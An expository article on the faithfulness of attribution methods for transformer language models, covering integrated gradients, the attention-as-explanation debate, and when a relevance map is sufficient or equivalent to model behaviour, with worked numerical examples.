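# Faithfulness of Attribution Methods for Transformers: When a Relevance Map Determines What the Model Does

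## Relevance maps and the question of faithfulness

An attribution method scores each part of a neural network's input, or each component inside the network, by how much it contributes to one output. The scores for one input and one output together form a relevance map. For a language model, the input is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the map is usually shown as a heat map, with high-scoring tokens in a darker colour. Researchers use these maps to find the cause of a wrong answer or to check whether a classifier relies on a word that should not matter. These uses assume that the map is faithful, meaning that it agrees with what the model computes, but an unfaithful map can still look sensible.

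### How a transformer computes a prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer begins by looking up a vector, the embedding, for each token. From then on it keeps one running vector per token position, the residual stream, and each layer adds its results to that vector. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update at one position as

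hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + (attention output of layer l) + (feed-forward output of layer l)

where hₗ is the residual stream after layer l. The feed-forward block works on each position separately. Attention moves information between positions. A layer has several attention heads, and each head computes a weight for every earlier position and for the current one: it takes the dot product of a "query" vector from the current position with a "key" vector from the other position, scales it, and applies the softmax function, which turns the products into positive weights that sum to one. The head then transforms the vectors at those positions, multiplies each by its weight and adds them up.

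After the last layer, the model normalises the final vector and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix. This gives one number, a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

Since every component adds its output to the residual stream, a logit also splits into a sum with one term for each head, each feed-forward block and the original embedding. This is why a relevance map can score heads and layers as well as tokens. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write out the sum in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. It is exact only if one treats the scale of the final normalisation as a constant, and each term includes only what a component adds directly to the logit, not its effect on later layers.

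### Four attribution methods on one function

Let f(x) be the output to explain, such as the logit of one token, and let x₁, …, xₙ be the input features. In a transformer each token is a long vector, so a method computes a score for every entry and then combines the entries into one score per token. Two plain numbers are enough to show how the methods differ. Take

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁² · x₂

at the input x₁ = 3, x₂ = 1, where f = 9.

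The gradient scores a feature by the derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the output changes when the feature changes slightly. Here ∂f/∂x₁ = 2x₁x₂ = 6 and ∂f/∂x₂ = x₁² = 9.

Gradient × input multiplies that derivative by the feature's value, giving xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. In a linear model, the derivative is the feature's coefficient, so the product is exactly what the feature adds to the output. In the example, the products are 3 · 6 = 18 and 1 · 9 = 9.

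Both scores depend on the slope at a single point, and the slope can mislead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use the one-variable network 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. The output climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so both scores are zero, although x is the only thing that could have raised the output. Their remedy, integrated gradients (IG), averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for the absence of information, to the input x:

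IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

On the flat network with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 for half of the path and 0 for the rest, so IG gives 2 · ½ = 1. For the two-feature function with baseline (0, 0), the points on the path are (3α, α). The first feature's score is 3 · ∫₀¹ 6α² dα = 6, and the second feature's score is 1 · ∫₀¹ 9α² dα = 3.

Leave-one-out removes a feature and records the change in output, f(x) − f(x without xᵢ), so it needs no derivative. If removal means setting the feature to zero, removing either feature makes the product x₁²x₂ zero, and each feature scores 9.

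| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Gradient × input | 18 | 9 | 27 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Leave-one-out, removal by zero | 9 | 9 | 18 |

The gradient ranks x₂ first, gradient × input and IG rank x₁ first, and leave-one-out ranks them equally. All of these numbers are correct. A small change in x₂ moves the output more than an equal change in x₁, and removing either feature brings the output to zero.

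Only the IG scores add up to the output. In general, IG scores sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. It follows from the chain rule, because the rate of change of f along the path is the sum over i of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ, and integrating that rate from α = 0 to α = 1 gives the total change in f. Completeness fixes the total but not how it is divided among the features. With the baseline (0, 1) in place of (0, 0), the output at the baseline is still 0 and the sum is still 9, but the scores become 9 and 0. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a baseline of zero embeddings. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, course notes on attribution, also lists padding tokens, mask tokens and average embeddings, and warns that the choice can change the scores dramatically.

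Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes an output score backwards through the network, using rules that divide each unit's score among the units feeding into it. The rules keep the total roughly constant, so the scores on the input tokens add up to about the output score.

Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey such methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. They ask researchers to report the baseline, the path and the meaning of "removal" along with the map. This is sensible, but a full account of the computation behind a map does not establish what readers can justifiably conclude from it about the model.

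### Faithfulness and plausibility

Most later work uses the distinction that Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) draw in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* between plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. Both terms were already in use, but many papers conflated them, and Jacovi and Goldberg asked researchers to state which one they were measuring. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend and an explanation of that prediction. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge will trust a false account of the model, and Jacovi and Goldberg think this may be the worst case.

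Jacovi and Goldberg also describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find highlighted words more convincing than highlighted punctuation, so they accept more of the right answers and perform better, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore reject user performance as a test of faithfulness, along with human ratings and human-made answer keys for which words should matter.

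Faithfulness is hard to test in practice because nobody has an independent record of the model's reasoning to compare a relevance map with. Researchers therefore use proxies, such as deleting the top-scored tokens and measuring the change in output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because the proxies rest on different assumptions and their results can vary across tasks and models.

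Jacovi and Goldberg expected every method to fail a strict yes-or-no standard, because an explanation is an approximation that loses information, so a critic can always find an input on which it departs from the model. They proposed degrees of faithfulness instead, for a particular model and task or for a particular region of inputs. Their argument is a good one against asking a map to reproduce everything a model does, but it has less force against narrower claims. For example, if the output at the baseline is known, completeness means that the sum of an IG map exactly determines the output at the input being explained, however much else the map leaves out.

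### The dispute over attention weights

Attention weights look like a ready-made relevance map because they are positive and sum to one, and the model already computes them. Many papers on language processing presented them as explanations before Jain and Wallace (2019) tested the practice in *Attention is not Explanation*. They worked mainly with BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that process a text in both directions, with a single attention mechanism on top.

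Their first experiment compared attention weights with gradient and leave-one-out scores, using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones. Mean correlation with the gradient ranged from 0.08 on a newsgroup task to 0.47 on one class of a medical task. When they replaced the BiLSTM with a simple encoder that processes each word separately, the correlations rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. They attribute the difference to the BiLSTM mixing the whole text into each position, so that a weight on a position is no longer a weight on the word there.

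Jain and Wallace's second experiment changed the attention weights and left the rest of the network alone. For one negative film review, the original weights fell heavily on "waste", but other weights that favoured "was" gave essentially the same output of 0.01. They found very different weights that left predictions nearly unchanged in every dataset, though not for most positive cases in a diabetes task. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, also altered the weights of trained classifiers and found that attention was a noisy guide to importance. Rankings based on gradients often predicted the effect of a change better than the size of the weights did.

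Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlation results but objected to how they had altered the attention weights. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights without changing the parameters that compute them, and had searched for alternatives separately for each text. Film reviews in the data average 179 tokens and the prediction is one number, so unsurprisingly many sets of weights lead to it. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole models to imitate the original predictions with different attention. These models succeeded, but their weights differed less from the originals than Jain and Wallace's had. Wiegreffe and Pinter then used each set of weights to guide a simple network with no access to context. On film reviews, the original weights gave an F1 score (a measure of accuracy, at most 1) of 0.905 and the adversarial weights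 gave 0.700. On a task about anaemia, the two scores were equal. The original weights thus carried usable information about the words, at least on some tasks, and the existence of alternative weights does not disprove this.

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that this debate was mostly about BiLSTM classifiers. For transformers, Brunner, Liu and colleagues proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) that infinitely many attention patterns give the same head output when a text has more tokens than the head dimension plus one. At one position, a head's output is a weighted sum of transformed vectors, one per token, and those vectors span a space no larger than the head dimension. With that many tokens, some nonzero changes to the weights sum to zero and also cancel out in the weighted sum. Small enough changes of this kind keep every weight positive, so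 the result is still a valid attention pattern. In BERT, an early transformer with a head dimension of 64, a text of 128 tokens leaves at least 63 independent directions in which the weights can change without affecting the output.

The proof treats the weights as free numbers, but a real head computes them from queries and keys. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) shows that the dimension of the key vector therefore strongly affects whether the weights are unique. Ferrando and colleagues raise a simpler objection that does not depend on uniqueness. An attention weight multiplies a vector, so a large weight on a short vector may contribute very little.

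In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) raised attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16 to 24 percent in small generative models. Retrieval from context did not change in GPT-2 or the 1-billion-parameter LLaMA-3.2, and gains and losses in OPT-1.3B roughly cancelled. The evidence is thin because the LLaMA runs used only two random seeds, and Dangal and Shakya confirmed the rise in attention only at short distances, while the null results concern long ones. It agrees with the earlier work, in which attention weights alone are an unreliable map of what matters to the output. This does not make gradients or leave-one-out scores the ground truth, and Jain and Wallace warned against treating them that way.

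### Two prompts with the same map

Suppose a bank uses a language model to sort loan applications. Two applications lead to the same decision, and an attribution method returns the same map for both, with most of the score on income and less on years of employment. An auditor has studied the first application and wants to know whether the model will treat the second the same way, for instance if the applicant's income rises.

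Jacovi and Goldberg found in the literature a Prediction Assumption, which holds that on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. They infer that similar decisions should have similar explanations, and dissimilar decisions dissimilar ones. The auditor needs the second inference because it rules out equal maps for very different decisions. But it covers only decisions the model has already made, and the auditor is asking about an edit.

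For the function x₁²x₂, two inputs can have the same relevance map even though the same change to each affects the output differently. The output is 9 at both (3, 1) and (1, 9). At both inputs, integrated gradients from the zero baseline gives the map (6, 3), gradient × input gives (18, 9), and leave-one-out gives (9, 9). Raising x₁ by one increases the output to 16 from the first input and to 36 from the second. Unlike these three methods, the plain gradient distinguishes the inputs before the change, with (6, 9) at the first and (18, 1) at the second.

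Two models can also share a relevance map. At (3, 1), the functions x₁²x₂ and 2x₁ + 3x₂ both output 9, and both have integrated gradients of (6, 3). When x₁ is zero and x₂ is still 1, x₁²x₂ outputs 0 and the linear function outputs 3.

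## What sufficient and equivalent mean for a relevance map

The auditor in the loan example infers equal behaviour from equal relevance maps. This inference is valid only for some maps and some kinds of behaviour, depending on how much information about the behaviour the scores retain.

### Sufficient, invariant and equivalent maps

For each case c in a set, such as all the applications that one loan model might receive, M(c) is the relevance map. B(c) is the behaviour that someone wants to infer from the map, such as the model's decision.

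- M is **sufficient** for B if M(c) = M(d) implies B(c) = B(d), for all cases c and d.
- M is **invariant** for B if B(c) = B(d) implies M(c) = M(d).
- M is **equivalent** to B if it is both sufficient and invariant.

Sufficiency means that the behaviour is a function of the map. If cases with equal maps always have equal behaviour, we can define h(m) as the behaviour shared by all cases whose map is m, so B(c) = h(M(c)) for every case c. We call h the decoder. Sufficiency requires only that a decoder exists, however complicated it is. Similarly, invariance means that the map is a function of the behaviour, and equivalence means that each is a function of the other.

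Sufficiency and invariance are each easy to achieve alone. A method that gives every input the map (0, 0) is invariant for any behaviour. A method that returns the input values as scores explains nothing, but it is sufficient for anything a known model does with its input.

For f = x₁²x₂, integrated gradients from the zero baseline gives (⅔f, ⅓f) at any input, gradient × input gives (2f, f), and leave-one-out gives (f, f). All three maps are equivalent to the output, so none of them could separate (3, 1) from (1, 9). The plain gradient is (2x₁x₂, x₁²). If the inputs are positive, the gradient determines them: x₁ is the square root of the second entry, and x₂ is the first entry divided by 2x₁. The gradient is then sufficient for everything this function does, including its response to an edit. It is not invariant for the output, since it differs between (3, 1) and (1, 9), which have the same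 output.

### One known model or one known input

The cases can be inputs or models, and the same attribution method can be sufficient in one setting and not in the other. When the cases are inputs, the model is fixed and the decoder can use any fact about it. When the cases are models, the input and baseline are fixed, and the decoder has to work for every model in some class but isn't given the identity of the model that produced the map.

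Integrated gradients satisfies completeness, which means that its attributions sum to f(x) − f(x′), where x′ is the baseline. For one known model and baseline, f(x′) is also known, so the map is sufficient for the output f(x). When the model is unknown, the map determines only the difference f(x) − f(x′). For example, f and f + 5 have the same derivatives everywhere, so they have the same integrated gradients at every input, even though their outputs differ by 5.

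Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, study the setting with a fixed input and an unknown model. They treat reading a map as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis might be that the output rises with income near this application, and the alternative that it falls. The user sees only the map, which determines the probability that they reject the null hypothesis. Specificity is the lowest probability of not rejecting the null hypothesis over all models that satisfy it, and sensitivity is the lowest probability of rejecting it over all models that satisfy the alternative.

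Suppose two models, one on each side of the test, have the same map. The user then rejects with the same probability p for both, so specificity is at most 1 − p and sensitivity is at most p. Their sum is at most 1, which a user could achieve by ignoring the map and tossing a coin. This is a worst-case standard, since one such pair makes the test fail even if training would almost never produce those models. The standard also depends on the class of models. Bilodeau and colleagues exempt linear models from their impossibility theorems because most attribution methods identify a linear model correctly. For example, a linear model's gradient is the list of its coefficients.

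The functions x₁ · x₂ and x₁ + x₂ − 1 illustrate how much two models can share at the input (1, 1). Removing a feature here means setting it to zero.

| At the input (1, 1) | x₁ · x₂ | x₁ + x₂ − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Gradient × input | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Leave-one-out | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Output with both features at zero | 0 | −1 |

The sum minus the product equals −(1 − x₁)(1 − x₂), which is zero whenever either feature is 1. Starting from (1, 1), the two functions therefore give the same output if only one feature changes, by any amount, and can differ only if both change. If the features stand for two words, the product depends on the words in combination, while the sum adds a separate contribution from each. The output and all three maps are not enough to tell which of these models produced them.

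Integrated gradients from (0, 0) does separate the functions, because its path changes both features at once. It gives (½, ½) for the product and (1, 1) for the sum. From the baseline (0, 1), only x₁ changes along the path, and the map is (1, 0) for both functions. Scores for pairs of features can also separate the functions. The interaction between the two features, f(1, 1) − f(0, 1) − f(1, 0) + f(0, 0), is 1 for the product and 0 for the sum. *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (Schwenke and Atzmueller, 2025) reports that such second-order scores have practical advantages in telling logical relations apart.

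These objections to the gradient don't apply when the model is known. For example, the gradient of x₁ · x₂ is (x₂, x₁), so anyone who knows that the model computes this product can recover the input from the map and compute the response to any edit.

### What counts as downstream

People often ask whether a map determines what happens "downstream", and the word can refer to quite different things.

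The simplest downstream functions depend only on the output being explained, such as whether a loan score passes a threshold. A map that is sufficient for the output is sufficient for all of these functions. If the output is the logit of one token, the probability of that token is not such a function, because the softmax also uses every other logit.

A relevance map for one prediction may not be sufficient for another prediction made from the same internal state. Suppose a model computes a state Z = (z₁, z₂) and passes it to two output heads (final layers that each turn the state into one prediction). The approval head computes z₁ · z₂ and the fraud head computes z₁ − z₂. Gradient × input, applied to the state for the approval head, gives the map (z₁z₂, z₁z₂). This map is equivalent to the approval score because each determines the other. It is not sufficient for the fraud score, because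 the states (2, 3) and (1, 6) both give an approval score of 6 and the map (6, 6), but their fraud scores are −1 and −5.

Adding 1 to z₁ raises the approval score to 9 when the state is (2, 3) and to 12 when it is (1, 6). Z determines both results, because everything after the edit depends only on the edited state. But Z may not determine how the model responds to an edited input. Suppose a sentiment model's state is the number of positive words minus the number of negative ones. A text with one positive word and a text with two positive words and one negative word both have the state 1. Deleting all negative words leaves the first text's state at 1 but changes the second's to 2. So a state does not determine how the model responds to edits made before that state, unless the state also determines the input.

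### The recovery lemma

A strong claim for a relevance map would be that it determines everything the model could do with some state Z. The following lemma shows exactly what this claim requires.

**Lemma.** A map M is sufficient for every function of Z if and only if one can recover Z from M.

*Proof.* If Z = r(M) for some function r, then any function g of the state satisfies g(Z) = g(r(M)), which is a function of M. For the converse, suppose M is sufficient for every function of Z. One such function is the identity, which returns Z unchanged. So Z is itself a function of M. ∎

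If a map has to be sufficient only for a fixed list of output heads, rather than for every head, it has to determine only what those heads compute, which may be much less than Z. But a single large head can require nearly all of Z. A language model's vocabulary usually has far more tokens than its final vector has entries. Except with unusual unembedding matrices, the normalised final vector can therefore be recovered from the next-token probabilities, even though these determine the logits only up to a shared additive constant. A map that is sufficient for the whole next-token distribution must then determine this vector too.

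The lemma limits what a map can determine when it has fewer dimensions than the input. Suppose a prompt has 10 tokens and the model represents each as a vector with 768 entries. Let Z be the ten embedding vectors, 7,680 numbers in all, and let M give one score per token, 10 scores in all. If Z can vary freely within some small region, and M changes continuously with Z, then there is some function of Z for which M is not sufficient.

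By the lemma, a sufficient M would have to give different scores for any two states in the region. Appending 7,670 zeros to each list of ten scores would then give a continuous, one-to-one map from an open region of 7,680-dimensional space into the same space. L. E. J. Brouwer proved in 1912 that the image of an open region under such a map is also open, so it contains a small ball around each of its points. But every point of this image ends in 7,670 zeros, so the image contains no ball.

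The argument depends on continuity, because a discontinuous map can encode many numbers as one by interleaving their digits. The gradients of ReLU networks jump when a unit switches on or off, but they are continuous within any region where no unit switches, so the limit still applies there.

Keeping one score for each of the 7,680 entries removes this obstacle, but it does not make a map sufficient. For example, gradient × input gives two scores for x₁ · x₂, and both equal the output. If a map is equivalent to an output, each determines the other, so the map is sufficient for functions of that output and nothing else.

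The dimension argument also allows positive results about behaviours with fewer dimensions. A classifier with C classes has only C − 1 free probabilities, because they sum to one. Shu (2025), in *Spatial Information Bottleneck for Interpretable Image Classification*, proves that, under conditions on the network, a gradient map can determine these probabilities near a given input.

### Why finite sets of prompts need a restricted decoder

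Although embedding vectors can vary continuously in principle, a language model can receive only finitely many prompts, because its vocabulary and maximum prompt length are finite. The dimension argument fails on a finite set. Suppose each prompt has its own list of 7,680 numbers, and its score is the sum of those numbers with random weights. Two prompts get the same score only if the weights satisfy a linear equation specific to that pair. There are finitely many pairs, so with probability one, weights drawn from a continuous distribution satisfy none of these equations. A single real number can therefore identify the prompt, and by the recovery lemma that number is sufficient for everything a known model does, with a lookup table as the decoder.

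The states of trained transformers have this property. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that different prompts almost surely have different final states at the last token. They fix two prompts and consider the squared distance between the two states as a function of the model's parameters. For smooth activation functions such as GELU, this function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of parameters with no volume. They rule out the first case by constructing one setting of the parameters at which the states differ. Random initialisation lands in the zero-volume set with probability zero, and they show that a finite number of gradient descent steps (with step sizes between 0 and 1) does not move the parameters into it.

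In billions of comparisons on six language models, Nikolaou and colleagues found no two prompts with the same state. Collisions can still be constructed, for example by giving two vocabulary items exactly the same embedding. The proof also treats parameters as real numbers, not the rounded numbers that computers store. With the same caveats, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension from the final state to the next-token distribution.

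If no two prompts have the same output distribution, then every map is invariant for that distribution, because invariance only restricts maps for prompts that share one. The distribution is also sufficient for the model's response to any edit of the prompt, because it identifies the prompt. Neither fact helps an auditor, who would have to recover the prompt from the distribution and then run the model on the edited version.

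Nikolaou and colleagues give a practical algorithm for recovering prompts from internal states. It goes through the prompt one position at a time, trying candidate tokens at each until the model produces a state that matches the observed one. The algorithm needs the states at every position of a layer, and they leave an efficient method that uses only the final state to future work. The decoder contains the whole model, so its success is very little evidence of what a person could learn from ten scores.

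Once the scores are rounded, different prompts must again share maps. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens, but ten scores between 0 and 1, rounded to four decimal places, allow only about 10⁴⁰ maps. So at least one rounded map must be shared by nearly ten million prompts. Exact sufficiency therefore depends on digits that no heat map displays. Most of those prompts would be nonsense, so the count does not show that two sensible loan applications share a map.

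For text, then, a claim of sufficiency has content only if it restricts the decoder. One natural restriction is that similar maps must come with similar behaviour:

|B(c) − B(d)| ≤ L · ‖M(c) − M(d)‖

for a stated constant L. If two maps differ by 0.001 and the loan scores differ by 5, then L is at least 5,000, and ordinary rounding would erase the difference between the applications.

Schwenke and Atzmueller propose a different kind of restriction. They argue that if saliency scores (their term for the scores in a relevance map) measure importance, some method must be able to classify from a set of inputs and their scores, much as one would use weights in a linear combination. Otherwise, they consider the scores ambiguous. Because the method receives the inputs as well as the scores, an unrestricted method could ignore the scores and run the model. The requirement therefore constrains the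 scores only because they want the method to be simple. Theirs averages the scores for each input value at each position, separately for each class, and classifies with the averages.

One study tested saliency methods on artificial data in which logical gates determine the class, with some irrelevant inputs for comparison. No method captured all the information needed for classification in every scenario. The methods also tended to encode information about the class in the order of the scores, whereas readers expect high scores to mark the inputs that matter for the class. A flexible decoder could use this information, but a person looking for the highest-scoring tokens would miss it. This is some evidence that unrestricted sufficiency is too lenient a standard, although small logical tasks are very different from language.

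### Sufficiency in statistics and prediction

The term "sufficient" comes from statistics. R. A. Fisher called a summary of data sufficient for an unknown parameter if, once the summary is known, the rest of the data provides no further information about the parameter. Formally, the distribution of the data given the summary does not depend on the parameter.

*Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (Chedid, 2026) gives an example that carries over to relevance maps. One of two equally likely sources generates a sequence of As and Bs. The first produces A with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2. The sequence AAB has probability 0.128 under the first source and 0.032 under the second, so the first source now has probability 0.8. The next symbol is A with probability 0.8 · 0.8 + 0.2 · 0.2 = 0.68. This calculation depends only on the number of As minus the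 number of Bs, so ABA and BAA also give 0.68. The difference in counts is therefore sufficient for the prediction, though not for a question about the order of the symbols. It is also invariant, because the predicted probability rises strictly with the difference, so the difference and the prediction are equivalent.

David Blackwell's work in the early 1950s on comparing sources of information for decision-making gives the statistical counterpart of the recovery lemma. He showed that one source is at least as good as another for every decision problem exactly when the second can be produced from the first by adding noise, without looking at the facts again. "Every decision problem" plays the same role here as "every function of Z" in the lemma. Statisticians call a sufficient summary minimal if it can be computed from any other sufficient summary. A map equivalent to a behaviour is minimal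 in this sense, because any map sufficient for the behaviour determines the behaviour, which in turn determines the equivalent map.

Chedid applies these ideas to attention. Under certain probabilistic assumptions, the weighted average in an attention head is the best estimate, by squared error, of the information the head is gathering. But Chedid points out that this average may still lack what the next prediction needs. For example, if two sources with values −1 and 1 are equally likely, their average is 0 and the square of that average is 0, but the average of their squares is 1. The summary needs to be predictively sufficient, meaning that the next token has the same probabilities given the summary as it has given the full context.

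When predictive sufficiency fails, Chedid divides the resulting loss into two parts, using an established formula:

expected excess loss = loss from the summary + loss from the prediction head

Suppose two equally likely contexts have next-token probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), and the model gives them the same summary. The best prediction from that summary is (0.5, 0.5), and its average log loss is about 0.368 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms) higher than if the context were known. A head that outputs (0.6, 0.4) adds about 0.020 nats. Better training of the head can remove the 0.020 but not the 0.368. An auditor who guesses a model's behaviour from a relevance map also makes two kinds of error. Some come from misreading the map, which practice can reduce, and the rest come from distinctions that the scores have lost.

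The analogy is limited because predictive sufficiency concerns the true next token, while a sufficient map concerns what the model does. If the model is wrong, a map can determine its output exactly and still omit evidence that would have given the right answer. By Shu's theorem, a gradient map is locally equivalent to the model's class probabilities, but it is sufficient for predicting the true label only if those probabilities are correct.

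### Other uses of the word

In work on explanations, "sufficiency" often refers to what remains after deleting part of an input or a model. An erasure test keeps the top-scored tokens, removes the others and measures how much the prediction changes, with a smaller change giving a better sufficiency score. A map can score well without being sufficient in the sense of determining the output. For a model that outputs x₁ and ignores x₂, the gradient is (1, 0) at every input. Keeping only x₁ leaves the prediction unchanged, which is the best possible score, but the gradient cannot determine the output because it stays the same while the output varies. A sufficient map can also score badly. If a method returns the input values as scores, its map for this model at (1, 5) is (1, 5), which determines the output. But the top-scored feature is x₂, and keeping only x₂ lowers the output from 1 to 0.

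A sufficient reason, in the logical sense, is a set of features whose values guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take. If x₁ and x₂ can each be only 0 or 1, then x₁ = 0 is a sufficient reason for x₁ · x₂ to be 0. It is not a sufficient reason for x₁ + x₂ − 1 to be 0, because that output is −1 when x₂ is also 0.

Researchers who study a model's internal mechanisms call a subset of its components, or circuit, sufficient if it reproduces some behaviour after they ablate everything else. The result can depend on whether they replace the other activations with zeros, averages or values from another prompt. The definition of a sufficient map doesn't involve this choice.

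## Proofs that a gradient map can determine the model's output

Several theorems give conditions under which gradients determine what a model computes. The weakest recover a single output by summing scores. Others recover all of a classifier's probabilities near one input, or its response to small edits. Gradients at every input determine the whole function up to a constant. Most of the stronger results need either a simpler network than a transformer or far more numbers than a heat map contains.

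### Exact sums from a frozen transformer

In a model that is linear apart from a bias, the gradient × input scores and the bias add up to the output. A transformer has this form at any single input if one freezes some of the quantities it computes, treating them as constants when taking derivatives.

Consider an attention head with two tokens, each represented by one number, x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1. The query comes from the second token, and the scores that enter the softmax are x₁x₂ · ln 3 and x₂² · ln 3. They differ by ln 3, so the softmax gives the first token three times the weight of the second, which makes the weights ¾ and ¼. The head multiplies each token by 4, averages the results with these weights and adds a bias of 1:

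output = ¾ · 8 + ¼ · 4 + 1 = 8

With the weights frozen, the derivative is ¾ · 4 = 3 for x₁ and ¼ · 4 = 1 for x₂. Gradient × input then gives scores of 6 and 1, and the sum of these scores and the bias is exactly 8.

The true gradient also includes the effect of the tokens on the weights. This raises the derivative for x₁ to 3.824 and happens to leave the one for x₂ at 1. The scores become 7.648 and 1, and with the bias they total 9.648, which is 1.648 too high. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) prove in *XAI for Transformers* that, under a centring assumption, this kind of surplus is twice the covariance between the attention scores and the vectors that the head averages. In the example the covariance is 0.824, and twice that is the full surplus of 1.648.

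Layer normalisation causes a larger error. It divides a vector by its spread, so doubling the vector barely changes the result. The gradient × input scores on the layer's input therefore sum to almost zero, regardless of the sum of the scores on its output. Ali and colleagues restore the sum by treating the attention weights and normalisation scales as constants, a method they present as a form of LRP.

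The remaining nonlinearities are the activation functions in the feed-forward blocks. One can replace each function with its tangent line at its input. For example, the Swish function, z · sigmoid(z), equals 0.731 at z = 1 and has slope 0.928 there, so its tangent line is 0.928z − 0.197. The constant −0.197 acts as another bias. After these steps, every layer is affine, meaning linear plus a constant.

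*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) shows that a ReLU network's output equals the input gradient times the input, plus each bias times the derivative of the output with respect to that bias. *LibraGrad* (2024), a paper on vision transformers, proves that this identity still holds when layers are composed. Suppose the first layer computes y = J₁x + c₁ and the second computes J₂y + c₂, where c₁ and c₂ collect the bias terms. Then the output is J₂J₁x + J₂c₁ + c₂. By the chain rule, J₂J₁ is the gradient of the whole network and J₂c₁ is the contribution of the first layer's biases, so the identity holds for two layers and, by repeating the argument, for any number.

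Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, applied the freezing idea to Llama 3, Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and other language models. Golden froze one factor of each activation, such as the sigmoid in Swish, instead of using tangent lines, which leaves no constant term. The ordinary gradient did not reproduce the final output vector, but multiplying the frozen gradient matrices by the token embeddings did, with a relative error of about 10⁻⁶ in 32-bit arithmetic and 10⁻³ in 16-bit arithmetic.

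If the bias total is part of the map, these maps are sufficient for the output even when the model is unknown, because the decoder only has to add. But they can be wrong about edits, including small ones. For the attention head above, with x₂ fixed at 1:

| New value of x₁ | True output | Predicted by the frozen gradient | Predicted by the true gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 8.388 | 8.300 | 8.382 |
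| 3 | 12.200 | 11.000 | 11.824 |
| 0 | 4.000 | 2.000 | 0.352 |

The true gradient is accurate for the smallest edit, as a derivative should be. The frozen gradient misses almost a quarter of the change, because raising x₁ also raises its attention weight. Neither gradient correctly predicts the effect of removing the first token. Golden reports that in language models the frozen matrices become very different a short distance from the input, but replies that real inputs are discrete tokens, so there is little need to explore the space between them. That is reasonable if the aim is to describe one prediction. But an auditor who wants to know the effect of replacing a word needs the matrices for the new prompt, and must run the model on that prompt to compute them.

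The exactness of the sum is also weaker evidence than it seems, because freezing enough of almost any formula makes it linear. For x₁²x₂ at (3, 1), freezing x₁² leaves 9 · x₂ and the map (0, 9), while freezing x₁x₂ leaves 3 · x₁ and the map (9, 0). Both maps sum to the output of 9, but each gives all the credit to a different feature. The feed-forward blocks of Llama 3 allow the same choice because they multiply two quantities that both depend on the input. Golden froze one of them, but freezing the other, along with the sigmoid inside the first, would have given an equally exact sum.

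### An exact sum across layers

The next-token probability is harder to divide than a logit because the final softmax is nonlinear. *IG-Lens* (Nguyen, 2026) divides it exactly, but among layers instead of tokens. Let f(h) be the probability of the predicted token when the model's final normalisation, unembedding and softmax act directly on a vector h. For a chosen set of layers, Nguyen applies integrated gradients to f along a path that starts at a baseline vector, passes through the residual stream after each chosen layer and ends at the final state. Each layer's share is the integral over the part of the path that ends at that layer's residual stream.

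By completeness, this is the change in f along that stretch, so

score of layer j = f(hⱼ) − f(hⱼ₋₁)

Adding the scores cancels every intermediate value and leaves f(final state) − f(baseline). The default version of the method therefore needs no gradients, since it can evaluate f at each layer and subtract.

Nguyen ran IG-Lens on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with the question "What is the capital of Vietnam?" For the token "capital" in the model's answer, layer 12 scored 0.959 and layer 14 scored −0.081, so the token was predictable by layer 12 and layer 14 briefly made it less so. For "anoi", the second half of "Hanoi", the last layer alone scored 0.59. For each token, the layer scores added up to the total rise in probability, 1.000 to three decimal places.

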